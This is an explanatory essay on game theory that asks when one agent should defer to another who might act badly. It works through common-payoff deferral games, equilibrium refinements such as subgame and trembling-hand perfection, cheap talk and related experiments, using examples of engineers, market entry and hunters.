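# Does deferring to another agent keep good incentives when that agent may act badly?

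## What does it mean for one agent to defer to another?

An agent defers when it could settle a matter itself but lets another agent decide. Managers defer to subordinates, and patients defer to surgeons. Someone who leaves a decision for tomorrow defers to their later self. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, models each case as a choice between a result the agent is sure of and whatever another agent produces.

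Whether one agent should defer to another depends on how the other will act, but how the other would act also depends on whether it is deferred to. Jessica Taylor (2018) describes a trap this creates in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a post on evidential decision theory (the view that an agent should rate an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken it). One agent expects another to choose badly, so it never gives the other control. Because the second agent never gets to act, it has no incentive to choose well, and the first agent's expectation persists.

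### The two-step game

The smallest game in which this can happen has two agents and at most two moves.

```
First agent
 ├─ keeps control ───────────────► payoff s
 └─ defers ──► Second agent
                ├─ acts badly ───► payoff b
                └─ acts well ────► payoff g
```

Game theorists call such a diagram a game tree. Each node is a point where an agent chooses, each branch is an available action, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff. The second agent knows that the first has deferred when it makes its own choice. The payoff from acting badly, b, is always smaller than the payoff from acting well, g. The size of s relative to b and g varies from game to game and matters a good deal.

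Two sets of numbers will serve as running examples.

| | First agent keeps control (s) | It defers, second agent acts badly (b) | It defers, second agent acts well (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Game 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose two engineers are jointly responsible for a machine that has broken down. In Game 1, the senior engineer can fit a patch that restores half the machine's output, or leave the job to a colleague who will either repair it fully or wreck it. Deferring is worthwhile only if the colleague is likely enough to repair it fully. In Game 2, the senior engineer can do nothing useful, and even a careless job by the colleague restores half the output. Deferring is then always worthwhile, though the colleague may restore only half. The payoffs of Game 2 come from a comment Taylor added under the post after finding a problem with its argument.

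Unless stated otherwise, both agents receive the same payoff in these games and all their variants. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) call this a common-payoff game in their textbook *Multiagent Systems*. In their example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must pick a side of the road, and both do well if they pick the same side, but neither cares which side it is. No player in a common-payoff game can gain at another's expense. The opposite extreme is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and many games mix the two. The agents in Game 1 would agree that the best outcome is for the first to defer and the second to act well.

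The numbers measure utility, which is how much an agent values an outcome after accounting for its attitude to risk. Money would not work as the measure because, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, most people would take a guaranteed sum of nearly a million over an even chance of two million or nothing, whereas an agent offered the same figures in units of utility would prefer the gamble. So in Game 1, both agents value an even chance of 1 or 0 the same as a certain 1/2. The scale is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every payoff in a game, or multiplying them all by 7, doesn't change any agent's preferences. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 are just convenient.

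### Strategies, payoffs and best replies

In game theory, a strategy fixes a choice at every node that belongs to an agent, including nodes that the agent's own earlier choices rule out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Each agent in Game 1 has one node and two actions, and so has two strategies. The second agent's strategies are "act badly if control arrives" and "act well if control arrives", and it has one or the other even if control never arrives. The theory requires this because the first agent cannot judge whether to defer without some view of what the second agent would do.

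Combining the strategies of Game 1 gives four cases:

| | Second agent would act badly | Second agent would act well |
|---|---|---|
| First agent keeps control | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First agent defers | 0 | 1 |

The tree has three endings and the table has four cells, because the payoff for keeping control appears twice. Shoham and Leyton-Brown treat such repetition as a drawback of writing a tree as a table, and in larger games the table can grow exponentially. In Game 1, the repeated 1/2 also shows where the trouble comes from, which is that the second agent's strategy doesn't affect anyone's payoff in the top row.

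Agents may also act with some probability. Let q be the probability that the first agent defers, and p the probability that the second agent acts well if control reaches it. The second agent may actually randomize, acting well with probability p, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown list other ways to interpret p. It can represent the first agent's uncertainty about a choice the second agent has already made, or a frequency, either over many rounds of play or across a population from which the second agent is drawn at random. The arithmetic is the same under each interpretation.

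An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the two-step game it is

(1 − q) × s + q × [(1 − p) × b + p × g].

If the first agent in Game 1 defers with probability 0.8 and the second would act well with probability 0.75, each agent's expected payoff is 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7.

The formula assumes, as standard game theory does, that changing p or q leaves the other unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this assumption with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If Ann holds Bob's choice fixed while she considers her options, she gains by defecting, whatever he does. But if she believes that his choice will match hers, the same payoffs make cooperating better, because she compares 3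 with 1.

A best reply is a strategy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff available, given what the others do. In Game 1 deferring brings the first agent p on average and keeping control brings it 1/2, so deferring is its only best reply when p is above 1/2, and keeping control when p is below. At exactly 1/2 either will do. For any payoffs in which b is less than g, deferring is the better choice if

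p > (s − b) / (g − b).

The right-hand side is 1/2 in Game 1. In Game 2 it is −1, and every probability is greater than −1, so deferring is always worthwhile.

Acting well rather than badly adds q × (g − b), or q in Game 1, to the second agent's expected payoff. In that game, if the first agent is certain to defer, the second agent's choice determines whether the payoff is 0 or 1. If the first agent defers one time in ten, acting well adds only 0.1. If it never defers, acting well adds nothing, so acting badly, acting well and tossing a coin are all best replies. An agent in that position is unmotivated, meaning that its choice doesn't affect its expected payoff because play never reaches it.

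A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Game 1, "defer" and "act well" form a Nash equilibrium. Both agents get 1, whereas the first would get 1/2 if it kept control and the second would get 0 if it acted badly. The game has at least one other Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and the definition doesn't explain how the agents come to have correct expectations about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this lack of explanation as a standing criticism of the concept, since each player's strategy has to be a best reply to what the others actually do, and players who choose without seeing one another's choices have no obvious way to know what that is.

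One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other agents do, and does better in at least one case. For the second agent in Game 1, "act well" weakly dominates "act badly" because both give it 1/2 when the first agent keeps control, but when the first agent defers, acting well gives it 1 and acting badly gives it 0. The dominance isn't strict because acting well would have to do better in both cases.

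Even when acting badly is weakly dominated, it can still be a best reply, but only if the second agent gives deferral a probability of exactly zero. Game theorists call a belief or strategy fully mixed if it gives every possibility a probability above zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any fully mixed belief. In Game 1, if the second agent puts the chance of deferral at one in a thousand, the expected payoff from acting well is 0.001 higher than from acting badly, which is enough for a payoff-maximising agent to act well.

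The remaining two terms are "on the path" and "off the path". The path is the single route through the tree that results when every agent follows its strategy. In Game 1, if the first agent defers, the second agent's choice is on the path. If the first agent keeps control, play ends at once and the second agent's choice is off the path, though its strategy still includes one. Reinhard Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, explains that he had devised an earlier concept to rule out equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour off the path, and concedes that it had not removed every difficulty.

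### Three reasons for acting badly

When someone declines to defer because "the other one would only make a mess of it", the complaint can rest on quite different grounds.

The second agent may have different goals from the first. In a variant of Game 1, the first agent's payoffs are unchanged, but the second agent privately gets 1 for acting badly and 0 for acting well. The second agent then has an incentive to act badly whenever there is any chance that it will get control. A first agent that foresees this keeps control and gets 1/2. Its distrust is justified, and the natural remedy is to change the second agent's payoffs or find another agent.

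The other agent may also make mistakes. Suppose it shares the first agent's aims and tries to act well, but fails one time in ten. Deferring in Game 1 is then worth 0.9, still far better than the 1/2 from keeping control. If it failed six times in ten, deferring would be worth only 0.4, and the first agent would do better to keep control. Here too, distrust is a judgement about a real property of the second agent, its reliability, which practice or better tools might improve and a few trials would reveal.

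The third ground is that the second agent is unmotivated because it never gets control. It may be fully competent and have the same goals as the first agent. But its expected payoff is the same whether it would act well or badly if given control, so it has no incentive to choose the better strategy. If its strategy is the bad one, the first agent is right to keep control, and as long as it does, the second agent has no reason to change.

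One natural objection is that an agent that actually found itself in control would compare 1 with 0 and choose 1, so it would no longer be indifferent. For decisions made in sequence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between settling on a complete plan before anyone moves and judging afresh at each node. The objection is correct about an agent that judges afresh. But an agent that compares whole plans in advance, certain that its turn will not come, finds them equally good, and Nash equilibrium requires nothing more.

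Of the three grounds, lack of motivation is the central puzzle because it can arise even between capable agents with identical interests, who could have had 1 instead of 1/2. If the second agent is incompetent or has conflicting interests, the first can be right to distrust it, and 1/2 is then the best the first could have had. Increasing g doesn't motivate the second agent when q is zero, because its stake in acting well is q × (g − b), which is then zero however large g is.

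## Why can deferral collapse when both agents want the same thing?

In Game 1, each agent has a reason to do its part if the other is likely enough to do the same. When both do their part, each gets a payoff of 1. But if neither is likely enough to do its part, neither has a reason to, and neither can improve the outcome by changing its behavior alone.

### The argument in Game 1

Suppose the first agent expects the second to act badly, so p = 0. Deferring would bring 0 and keeping control brings 1/2, so the first agent keeps control (q = 0). The second agent then has no incentive to plan to act well, so planning to act badly is a best reply. If it does plan to act badly, the first agent's expectation is correct, and the two are in a Nash equilibrium that gives them half of what they could have had.

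The expectation needn't be so bleak. If the second agent would act well with probability 0.3, deferring is worth 0.3 and the first agent still keeps control. Any p up to the break-even value of 1/2 has the same effect. Going through the possible values of q gives every equilibrium of the game:

| Probability of deferral | First agent is content if | Second agent's best reply | Equilibria | Payoff to each |
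|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | p ≤ 1/2 | any p | every p from 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| q between 0 and 1 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | none | – |
| q = 1 | p ≥ 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 1 | 1 |

There are infinitely many bad equilibria and one good one, but we can't infer from these numbers which kind is more likely. In every bad equilibrium, the first agent keeps control and the game ends, so an outside observer can't tell them apart.

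For other payoffs, the collapse can happen whenever s is at least b and less than g. With b = 0 and g = 1, the break-even value is s. If the senior engineer's patch restores nine tenths of the machine's output, the first agent won't defer to a colleague who would succeed eight times in ten, and the pair loses only 0.1 in a collapse. If the patch restores one tenth, the first agent keeps control only if it expects the colleague to succeed at most one time in ten, but the pair then loses 0.9 in a collapse. In Game 2, s is below b, so the only equilibrium is the good one.

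To use the break-even value, the first agent needs an estimate of p. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players in games of this kind should assign their own probabilities to every later choice and reason backwards from the end, as if facing a one-person decision. A first agent that did this, and thought its colleague sensible, might put p at 0.9 and defer. In a Nash equilibrium, p must instead match the second agent's actual strategy, and when q is 0 that strategy could be anything.

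The second agent gains gradually less from acting well as q falls, but acting well remains its only best reply as long as q is above zero, even at q = 0.000001. Deferral can collapse only when q is exactly zero.

The collapse also depends on the other agent using a strategy that no careful agent would choose, because acting badly is weakly dominated, and so is every mixture of acting badly and acting well. If acting badly were strictly dominated, no Nash equilibrium could include it.

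*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives an example of the same flaw between players who are not in conflict. Smith and then Jones choose a disk size, Large or Small. Both do better if the sizes match, and best if both are Large. In one Nash equilibrium, though, Smith picks Small because Jones would answer Small to anything, including Large. Answering Large with Small would hurt Jones, but planning to do so doesn't lower Jones's payoff as long as Smith is certain not to choose Large. Rasmusen calls such equilibria weak, and notes that this one would no longer be an equilibrium if there were even a small chance of Smith choosing Large by mistake.

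### The market-entry game

Economists know this structure best from a game in which the players' interests conflict. In Rasmusen's version, a firm decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. The monopolist earns 300 if the firm stays out. Entry costs the firm 10. If it enters, the monopolist can either share the market, in which case the two split revenue of 100 evenly, or start a price war, in which case neither earns any revenue.

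| | First mover holds back | First mover goes ahead, second acts badly | First mover goes ahead, second acts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | 0 | −10 | 40 |
| Incumbent | 300 | 0 | 50 |
| Each agent in Game 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

"Acting well" here means acting in the entrant's interest. The entrant's break-even probability is (0 + 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.2, so it stays out if it thinks the incumbent is less likely than that to share. Once the entrant stays out, planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, so "stay out" and "fight" form a Nash equilibrium. The threat is empty because an incumbent facing a new rival would get 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because it requires strategies to be best replies even at nodes that play never reaches.

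So far the two games match, including the tie that sustains the bad equilibrium, but they differ in who gains from it. The incumbent gets 300 if the entrant fears a price war and only 50 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to encourage that fear. The second agent in Game 1 gets 1/2 if the first distrusts it and 1 if the first trusts it. Neither agent in Game 1 has made a threat or gains from the expectation of bad behaviour.

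Rasmusen points out that if the incumbent could commit in advance to fighting, its threat would become credible and it would never have to carry it out. If the second agent in Game 1 could likewise commit to acting well, it would do so, the first agent would defer, and both would get 1.

The two games also differ in whether both agents could gain by changing strategy together. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. Moreno and Wooders (1996) describe two stricter concepts that consider groups. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, requires that no coalition can change strategy together in a way that benefits all its members. The later coalition-proof equilibrium of Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston requires this only for joint changes that are self-enforcing. The bad equilibria of Game 1 fail both tests, because the agents could switch together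 to "defer" and "act well", gain 1/2 each, and have no reason to switch back. The entry game's bad equilibrium passes both, because no joint change could give the incumbent more than 300.

These tests assume that the agents can arrange a joint change, and agents who choose separately may have no means of doing so.

### Might an indifferent agent not act well anyway?

Nash equilibrium has no rule for breaking ties, so it allows the second agent to plan to act badly even when it would lose nothing by acting well. Sensible agents may well not plan this way, but predicting that they won't requires adding a tie-breaking rule.

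The first agent also cannot safely rely on the tie being broken in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a condition that some game theorists call "privacy of tie-breaking", which means that when two strategies are equally good for a player, the other players cannot know which it will choose. On this view, the first agent has no right to assume that its colleague would act well, or that it would act badly. But if the first agent remains unsure and puts p at 0.4, it still keeps control.

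Small changes in payoff also break the tie. Suppose the junior engineer must read the manual the night before to do the repair properly, and reading it lowers each engineer's payoff by 0.01. If the senior engineer is certain to keep control, both get 0.49 if the junior reads and 0.5 if not. The junior then strictly prefers not to read, so the collapse no longer depends on a tie. If reading instead raises each payoff by 0.01, perhaps because the manual is useful for something else, the junior does better by reading whatever the senior does. The junior therefore reads, the senior defers, and the collapse disappears. The argument that an agent "might as well" plan to act well holds only if planning to do so doesn't lower its payoff.

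### Would both agents not pick the better equilibrium?

An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In Game 1, the good equilibrium payoff-dominates all the bad ones, with a payoff of 1 rather than 1/2. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed, as a principle of rationality, that players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that the principle does not explain why players should do so, and report that Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a stopgap.

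Nash equilibrium doesn't include a principle for selecting the better equilibrium, because its definition applies to each set of strategies separately and doesn't rank one equilibrium above another. Gold and Colman use a game called Hi-Lo to show why individual rationality alone doesn't lead to the better equilibrium. Two players each choose High or Low without seeing the other's choice. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. A player has a reason to choose High only if the other is likely enough to choose it too, and the other player is in the same position. Reasoning about best replies is therefore circular and never favours High, although virtually everybody in experiments chooses it.

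The circularity in Game 1 is weaker than in Hi-Lo. A Hi-Lo player has reason to choose High only if they think the other player will choose it with probability above 1/3, and a player who expects Low does strictly worse by choosing High. In Game 1, any chance that the first agent will defer, however small, gives the second agent reason to act well, and the second agent loses nothing by acting well if the first never defers. Anyone who thinks High is the rational choice in Hi-Lo should therefore find it easier to accept that acting well is rational in Game 1.

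Greater concern for the other agent would not help. Gold and Colman consider players who put a weight λ on their own payoff and 1 − λ on the other's. When both payoffs equal x, the weighted total is λx + (1 − λ)x = x. Complete altruists playing Game 1 would therefore have the same payoffs and equilibria as complete egoists.

Gold and Colman favour a different approach, in which players reason as a team. They ask what "we" should do, find the combination of strategies that is best for the group, and each do their part in it. In Game 1, the only best combination is "defer" and "act well". This solution works if each agent knows that the other reasons this way, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two colleagues would probably think much like this. But team reasoning treats the pair as a single agent, whereas the collapse argument concerns two agents who each choose a best reply to the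 other.

### Would talking first help?

The second agent could say that it would act well. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't committed to following through. Whether the first agent should believe it depends on what the second agent would gain or lose by lying.

Aumann used a version of the Stag Hunt to argue against believing a promise to cooperate. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. A hunter who intends to hunt hares still wants the other to hunt the stag, because he then gets 8 rather than 7. He would therefore promise to hunt the stag whatever he intended to do, so the other hunter learns nothing about his plans from the promise. According to Gold and Colman, this argument persuaded Harsanyi to drop payoff dominance.

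It doesn't apply to the second agent in Game 1. If that agent intended to act badly and the first believed its promise, the first would defer and both would get 0. If the first distrusted it, the second would get 1/2. So the second agent wants its promise to be believed only if the promise is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) call this property self-signalling in *Cheap Talk*. In a common-payoff game, a lie that leads the listener into a mistake hurts the liar as much as the listener.

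Talk still doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If the first agent ignores whatever the second says, the second has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if those words carry no information, the first is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin show that such a "babbling" equilibrium always exists. They also think it is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to lie. That is surely right about people, but it is a further assumption that isn't part of the definition of Nash equilibrium.

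Experiments suggest that talk greatly helps players coordinate in practice. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play three variants of Aumann's game. When one player in each pair first sent a written message about their intended move, 86% of pairs reached the better equilibrium. Without messages, between 13% and 21% did. So even where Aumann's argument applies, most receivers believed the promise and most senders kept it.

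Charness also cites an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which one option paid 800 whatever the other player did, much as keeping control does in Game 1. The other option paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing to a player who chose it alone. In the later rounds, no pairs reached the better outcome without messages, 53% did when one player could send a message, and 90% did when both could. The failure without messages is evidence against the idea that people will always find the better equilibrium unaided once there is a safe alternative. It is weaker evidence against that idea in Game 1, where only the first agent has anything to lose by aiming for the better outcome.

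## Which refinements of equilibrium restore the second agent's incentive?

The bad equilibria of Game 1 depend on two mutually supporting expectations, that the second agent would act badly and that the first will keep control. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit Selten with recognizing in 1965 that two players' irrational expectations can each make the other player look rational. In their example, the first player's payoffs are those of Game 1 multiplied by four. Selten's insight started a search for refinements, extra conditions that a Nash equilibrium must meet to count as a sensible prediction.

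One obvious refinement bans weakly dominated strategies. That is enough in Game 1, where only "act well" survives the ban, so the first agent defers. Longer games may need several rounds, in which we delete the dominated strategies and then delete any that have become dominated in the smaller game. But Hillas and Kohlberg show that the result can depend on the order of deletion. In their example, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

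| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top dominates both Middle and Bottom. If we delete Bottom first, Left dominates Right for the column player, and the row player ends up with 2. If we delete Middle first, Right dominates Left, and the row player ends up with 1. With the best-known refinements, we avoid this dependence on the order of deletion by asking what an agent would do if play reached that agent.

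### Subgame perfection

A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node, contains everything that follows it, and would make sense as a game on its own. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that aren't reached when the agents follow these strategies.

Game 1 has two subgames, the whole game and the second agent's choice after a deferral. In the smaller subgame, the second agent gets 1 for acting well and 0 for acting badly, so the only equilibrium is to act well, and p = 1. The first agent then gets 1 by deferring and 1/2 by not deferring, so it defers, and only the good equilibrium remains. Solving a game from its last choice back to its first is called backward induction. Game 2 has no bad equilibrium to remove.

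Under subgame perfection, the second agent can no longer justify a plan merely by comparing whole plans in advance and finding them equally good. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) describes the underlying idea as an assumption that rational players look ahead and pursue their goals whatever happened in the past.

The remedy works only if the second agent chooses after learning that it has control. Suppose the junior engineer is away and has to leave sealed instructions, which a technician will follow if the senior engineer defers. The payoffs are those of Game 1, but the junior now commits to a plan without knowing whether anyone will use it. The junior therefore has a single information set, which is a group of nodes that the junior cannot tell apart. A subgame cannot start partway through such a group, so the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium is then subgame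 perfect, and the collapse is possible again.

### Trembling-hand perfection

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten introduced a stricter concept based on small mistakes. To apply it, we change the game so that every action has at least a small positive probability of being taken, if only by mistake. We then find the Nash equilibria of this perturbed game and let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one way of shrinking these probabilities.

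*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives an equivalent test for simultaneous-move games. An equilibrium passes if some sequence of fully mixed strategies approaches it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every member of the sequence. The bad equilibria of Game 1 fail because any chance of deferral makes acting well the second agent's only best reply.

Suppose each agent in Game 1 takes the action it didn't intend with probability 0.01. If the first agent intends to keep control, it still defers by accident one time in a hundred. Acting well then brings the second agent 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, and acting badly brings it 0.495, so acting well is its only best reply. The first agent can now expect the second to act well with probability 0.99, allowing for the second agent's own slips. Deferring therefore brings it 0.99 on average, while keeping control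 brings it 1/2, so the first agent defers on purpose.

| Probability of a slip | Second agent's gain from acting well if the first intends to keep control | First agent's payoff from deferring | Payoff to each in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9851 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9985 |

The accidental deferrals rule out the expectation that would have kept the second agent from getting control at all. They have almost no effect in the final equilibrium, where the second agent gets control nearly every time. The same calculation removes the bad equilibria when the junior engineer leaves sealed instructions, because there is a 0.01 chance that the technician will need them.

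This argument fails if preparing to act well takes effort. In the earlier example, the effort of reading the manual subtracts 0.01 from each engineer's payoff. If the senior defers by accident with probability ε, reading changes the junior's expected payoff by ε − 0.01, so the junior does better not to read when ε is below 0.01. Trembling-hand perfection takes the limit as ε goes to zero, so the bad equilibrium survives. If the senior could see whether the junior had read the manual, subgame perfection would be enough to rule out that equilibrium. The senior would defer to a junior who had read the manual, and the junior would read it to get 0.99 rather than 0.5.

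Uncertainty about payoffs gives the same result without assuming accidental deferral. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the senior engineer detests patching machines and would defer to anybody. The junior then gains 0.001 by acting well, which again rules out the collapse. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, reports a general result of this kind by Bhaskar and Stinchcombe. In game trees where each player moves at most once on any path, and barring coincidental ties in the payoffs, only the backward-induction equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games with slightly uncertain payoffs.

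### Sequential equilibrium

When an agent cannot tell how control reached it, its best choice may depend on what it thinks happened earlier. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) therefore makes beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for every player and, for every information set, a probability for each node in it. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that each player's strategy is optimal from each of its information sets onwards, given its beliefs there. The beliefs must also be consistent. At information sets that the strategies reach with positive probability, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) determines the beliefs. At the others, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so Kreps and Wilson apply it to a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability and approach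 the equilibrium strategies, then use the limit of the resulting beliefs.

In Game 1, the second agent has only one node and faces no uncertainty, so sequential rationality makes it act well, as subgame perfection did. To separate the two concepts, suppose the senior engineer can keep control for a payoff of 1/2, hand over the machine intact, or dismantle it and then hand it over. The junior has to choose a method before opening the casing, without knowing whether the machine is intact.

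| | Machine intact | Machine dismantled |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A:** junior acts badly | 0 | 0 |
| **Version A:** junior acts well | 1 | 1/4 |
| **Version B:** junior salvages parts | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Version B:** junior repairs | 1 | 0 |

In version A, "keep control" and "act badly" form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect because no subgame starts at the junior's choice. But acting well is better for the junior in both states, so it is optimal whatever the junior believes. In every sequential equilibrium, the junior therefore acts well and the senior hands over the intact machine. The same is true in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

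In version B, the junior's best choice depends on the state of the machine. If μ is the probability that the machine is intact, repairing is worth μ and salvaging is worth (1 − μ)/4, so salvaging is better whenever μ is below 1/5. Suppose the senior intends to keep control but hands over a dismantled machine by mistake with probability 0.01 and an intact one with probability 0.001. A junior who is given control then puts μ at 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09, and salvages. The senior gets at most 1/4 by handing the machine to a junior who will salvage, so the senior keeps control. This remains true if both probabilities shrink in the same ten-to-one ratio, so the bad equilibrium is both sequential and trembling-hand perfect. The two engineers lose half of what they could have had, even though the junior has a proper incentive and they share the same payoffs.

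Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, gives a similar example with identical payoffs and objects that beliefs about events off the equilibrium path can be largely arbitrary, even though equilibrium strategies must be best replies. His alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires strategies to be sequentially rational under every consistent belief. Salvaging fails this test in version B because some consistent beliefs have μ = 1. However, some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium, whereas Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember their past moves and information has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

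Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium, and the two concepts coincide for almost all payoffs. The sealed-instructions game is an exception because the payoff from keeping control is the same whatever the instructions. When the senior is sure to keep control, the junior correctly believes that nobody will read the instructions, so writing bad ones is sequentially rational. Trembling-hand perfection rules out bad instructions because it also checks the junior's choice in the perturbed games, where there is a small chance that the instructions will be used.

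Watson (2025) writes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that economists rarely use either concept directly, partly because suitable sequences of fully mixed strategies are cumbersome to find and partly because neither concept is defined for games with infinitely many actions. They prefer perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also pairs strategies with beliefs but restricts the beliefs without using trembles. The choice of concept makes no difference in Game 1, where any requirement of sequential rationality makes the second agent act well.

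### Agents who move more than once

In a longer chain, control may return to the first agent, as in this common-payoff game from Philip Reny (1992), which Dilmé uses as a running example:

```
First agent
 ├─ stops ─────► payoff 2
 └─ goes on ───► Second agent
                  ├─ stops ─────► payoff 1
                  └─ goes on ───► First agent
                                   ├─ acts badly ──► payoff 0
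                                   └─ acts well ───► payoff 3
```

Backward induction leads both agents to go on and collect 3. Whether trembles lead to the same result depends on the kind of mistake an agent makes.

Selten represented such games in the agent normal form, which replaces a player who moves at several information sets with a separate agent for each set, all with that player's payoffs. These agents tremble independently, so a slip at the start of the game isn't evidence that another will follow. If the first agent's last move goes wrong with probability 0.01, going on is worth 2.97 to the second agent, against 1 for stopping. If the second agent also slips with probability 0.01, going on is worth about 2.95 to the first, against 2 for stopping, so both go on.

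Now suppose that the first agent trembles once, when it chooses a complete plan. It adopts the plan "go on, then act badly" by mistake with probability 0.01, and every other unintended plan with probability 0.0001. If the first agent intends to stop but the second agent gets a turn, the first agent must have mistakenly adopted either "go on, then act badly" or the much rarer "go on, then act well." The probability that it adopted the bad plan is 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99. Going on is therefore worth only about 0.03 to the second agent, so it stops and takes 1. Foreseeing this, the first agent stops immediately and takes 2. The collapse returns even though the agents have identical payoffs and every plan has a positive probability.

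Trembling-hand perfection in the agent form also has the odd consequence of allowing a weakly dominated plan, which Blume and Meier (2019) illustrate in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* with another common-payoff game. The first agent can choose between 1 and 0 itself or let a second agent choose. If the first agent expects to slip two times in a hundred when it chooses, and expects the second to slip only once in a hundred, it should defer and get an expected payoff of 0.99 rather than 0.98. Deferring stays better as the slip probabilities shrink in proportion, so it is part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the agent form. But keeping control and choosing 1 weakly dominates deferring, because that plan always yields 1, while the second agent might choose 0.

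Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, avoids this by having players allow for other people's slips but not for their own future ones. But it also allows a player who could take 1 immediately to leave herself a later choice between 1 and 0 instead, because she ignores the risk that she will slip. Blume and Meier propose that players treat their own future slips as possible but infinitely less likely than slips by others. Under their concept, the first agent keeps control in the first example, and the player in the second takes 1 immediately.

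### What does an unexpected move reveal?

The main criticism of these refinements concerns how an agent should interpret a move that the theory rules out. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, describes a game in which the second player gets a turn only if the first has departed from every Nash equilibrium. He asks whether the second player should ignore this evidence or consider that the first might also act against their shared interest at its next move. Backward induction assumes that every player will be rational from then on, even one who has just made an apparently irrational move.

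In Game 1, this criticism doesn't affect the second agent's incentive. The second agent moves last and still chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0, whether the first agent deferred by mistake, from confusion or as part of a clever plan. Dilmé proves more generally that if no player moves more than once on any path, interpreting an unexpected move as a one-off mistake supports the same outcomes as interpreting it as a sign of irrationality. In Reny's game, the interpretation matters because the second agent's payoff from going on depends on what the first does next. Going on is worthwhile only if the first agent has more than a 1/3 chance of then acting well.

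One reply is to treat unexpected moves as isolated mistakes. A surgeon who drops an instrument is probably still competent, and on this view the second agent in Reny's game should continue. This makes backward induction coherent, but it assumes without argument that mistakes are independent. Reny proposed a weaker concept, weakly sequential equilibrium, which doesn't require a player's strategy to be optimal at information sets that the strategy itself rules out. In his game, it allows the second agent to conclude from an unexpected move that the first agent is irrational and to stop.

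Ganzfried objects to trembles for a different reason. He argues that someone who sees an opponent make one irrational move has evidence of that mistake, but no reason to assume that every player takes every possible action with positive probability. His concept allows only for the mistakes needed to explain what a player has observed. This still restores the second agent's incentive in Game 1, because the second agent needs to accept only that the first has deferred.

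Another reply is forward induction, in which players interpret a surprising move as part of a rational plan whenever they can. In Reny's game, the first agent could have had 2 for certain, and giving that up makes sense only in pursuit of 3. The second agent should therefore expect the first to act well at the end, and should go on. In version B of the engineers' game, handing over a dismantled machine can never bring the senior more than 1/4, while keeping control guarantees 1/2. A junior who assumes that the senior had a sensible reason for deferring will conclude that the machine is intact and repair it.

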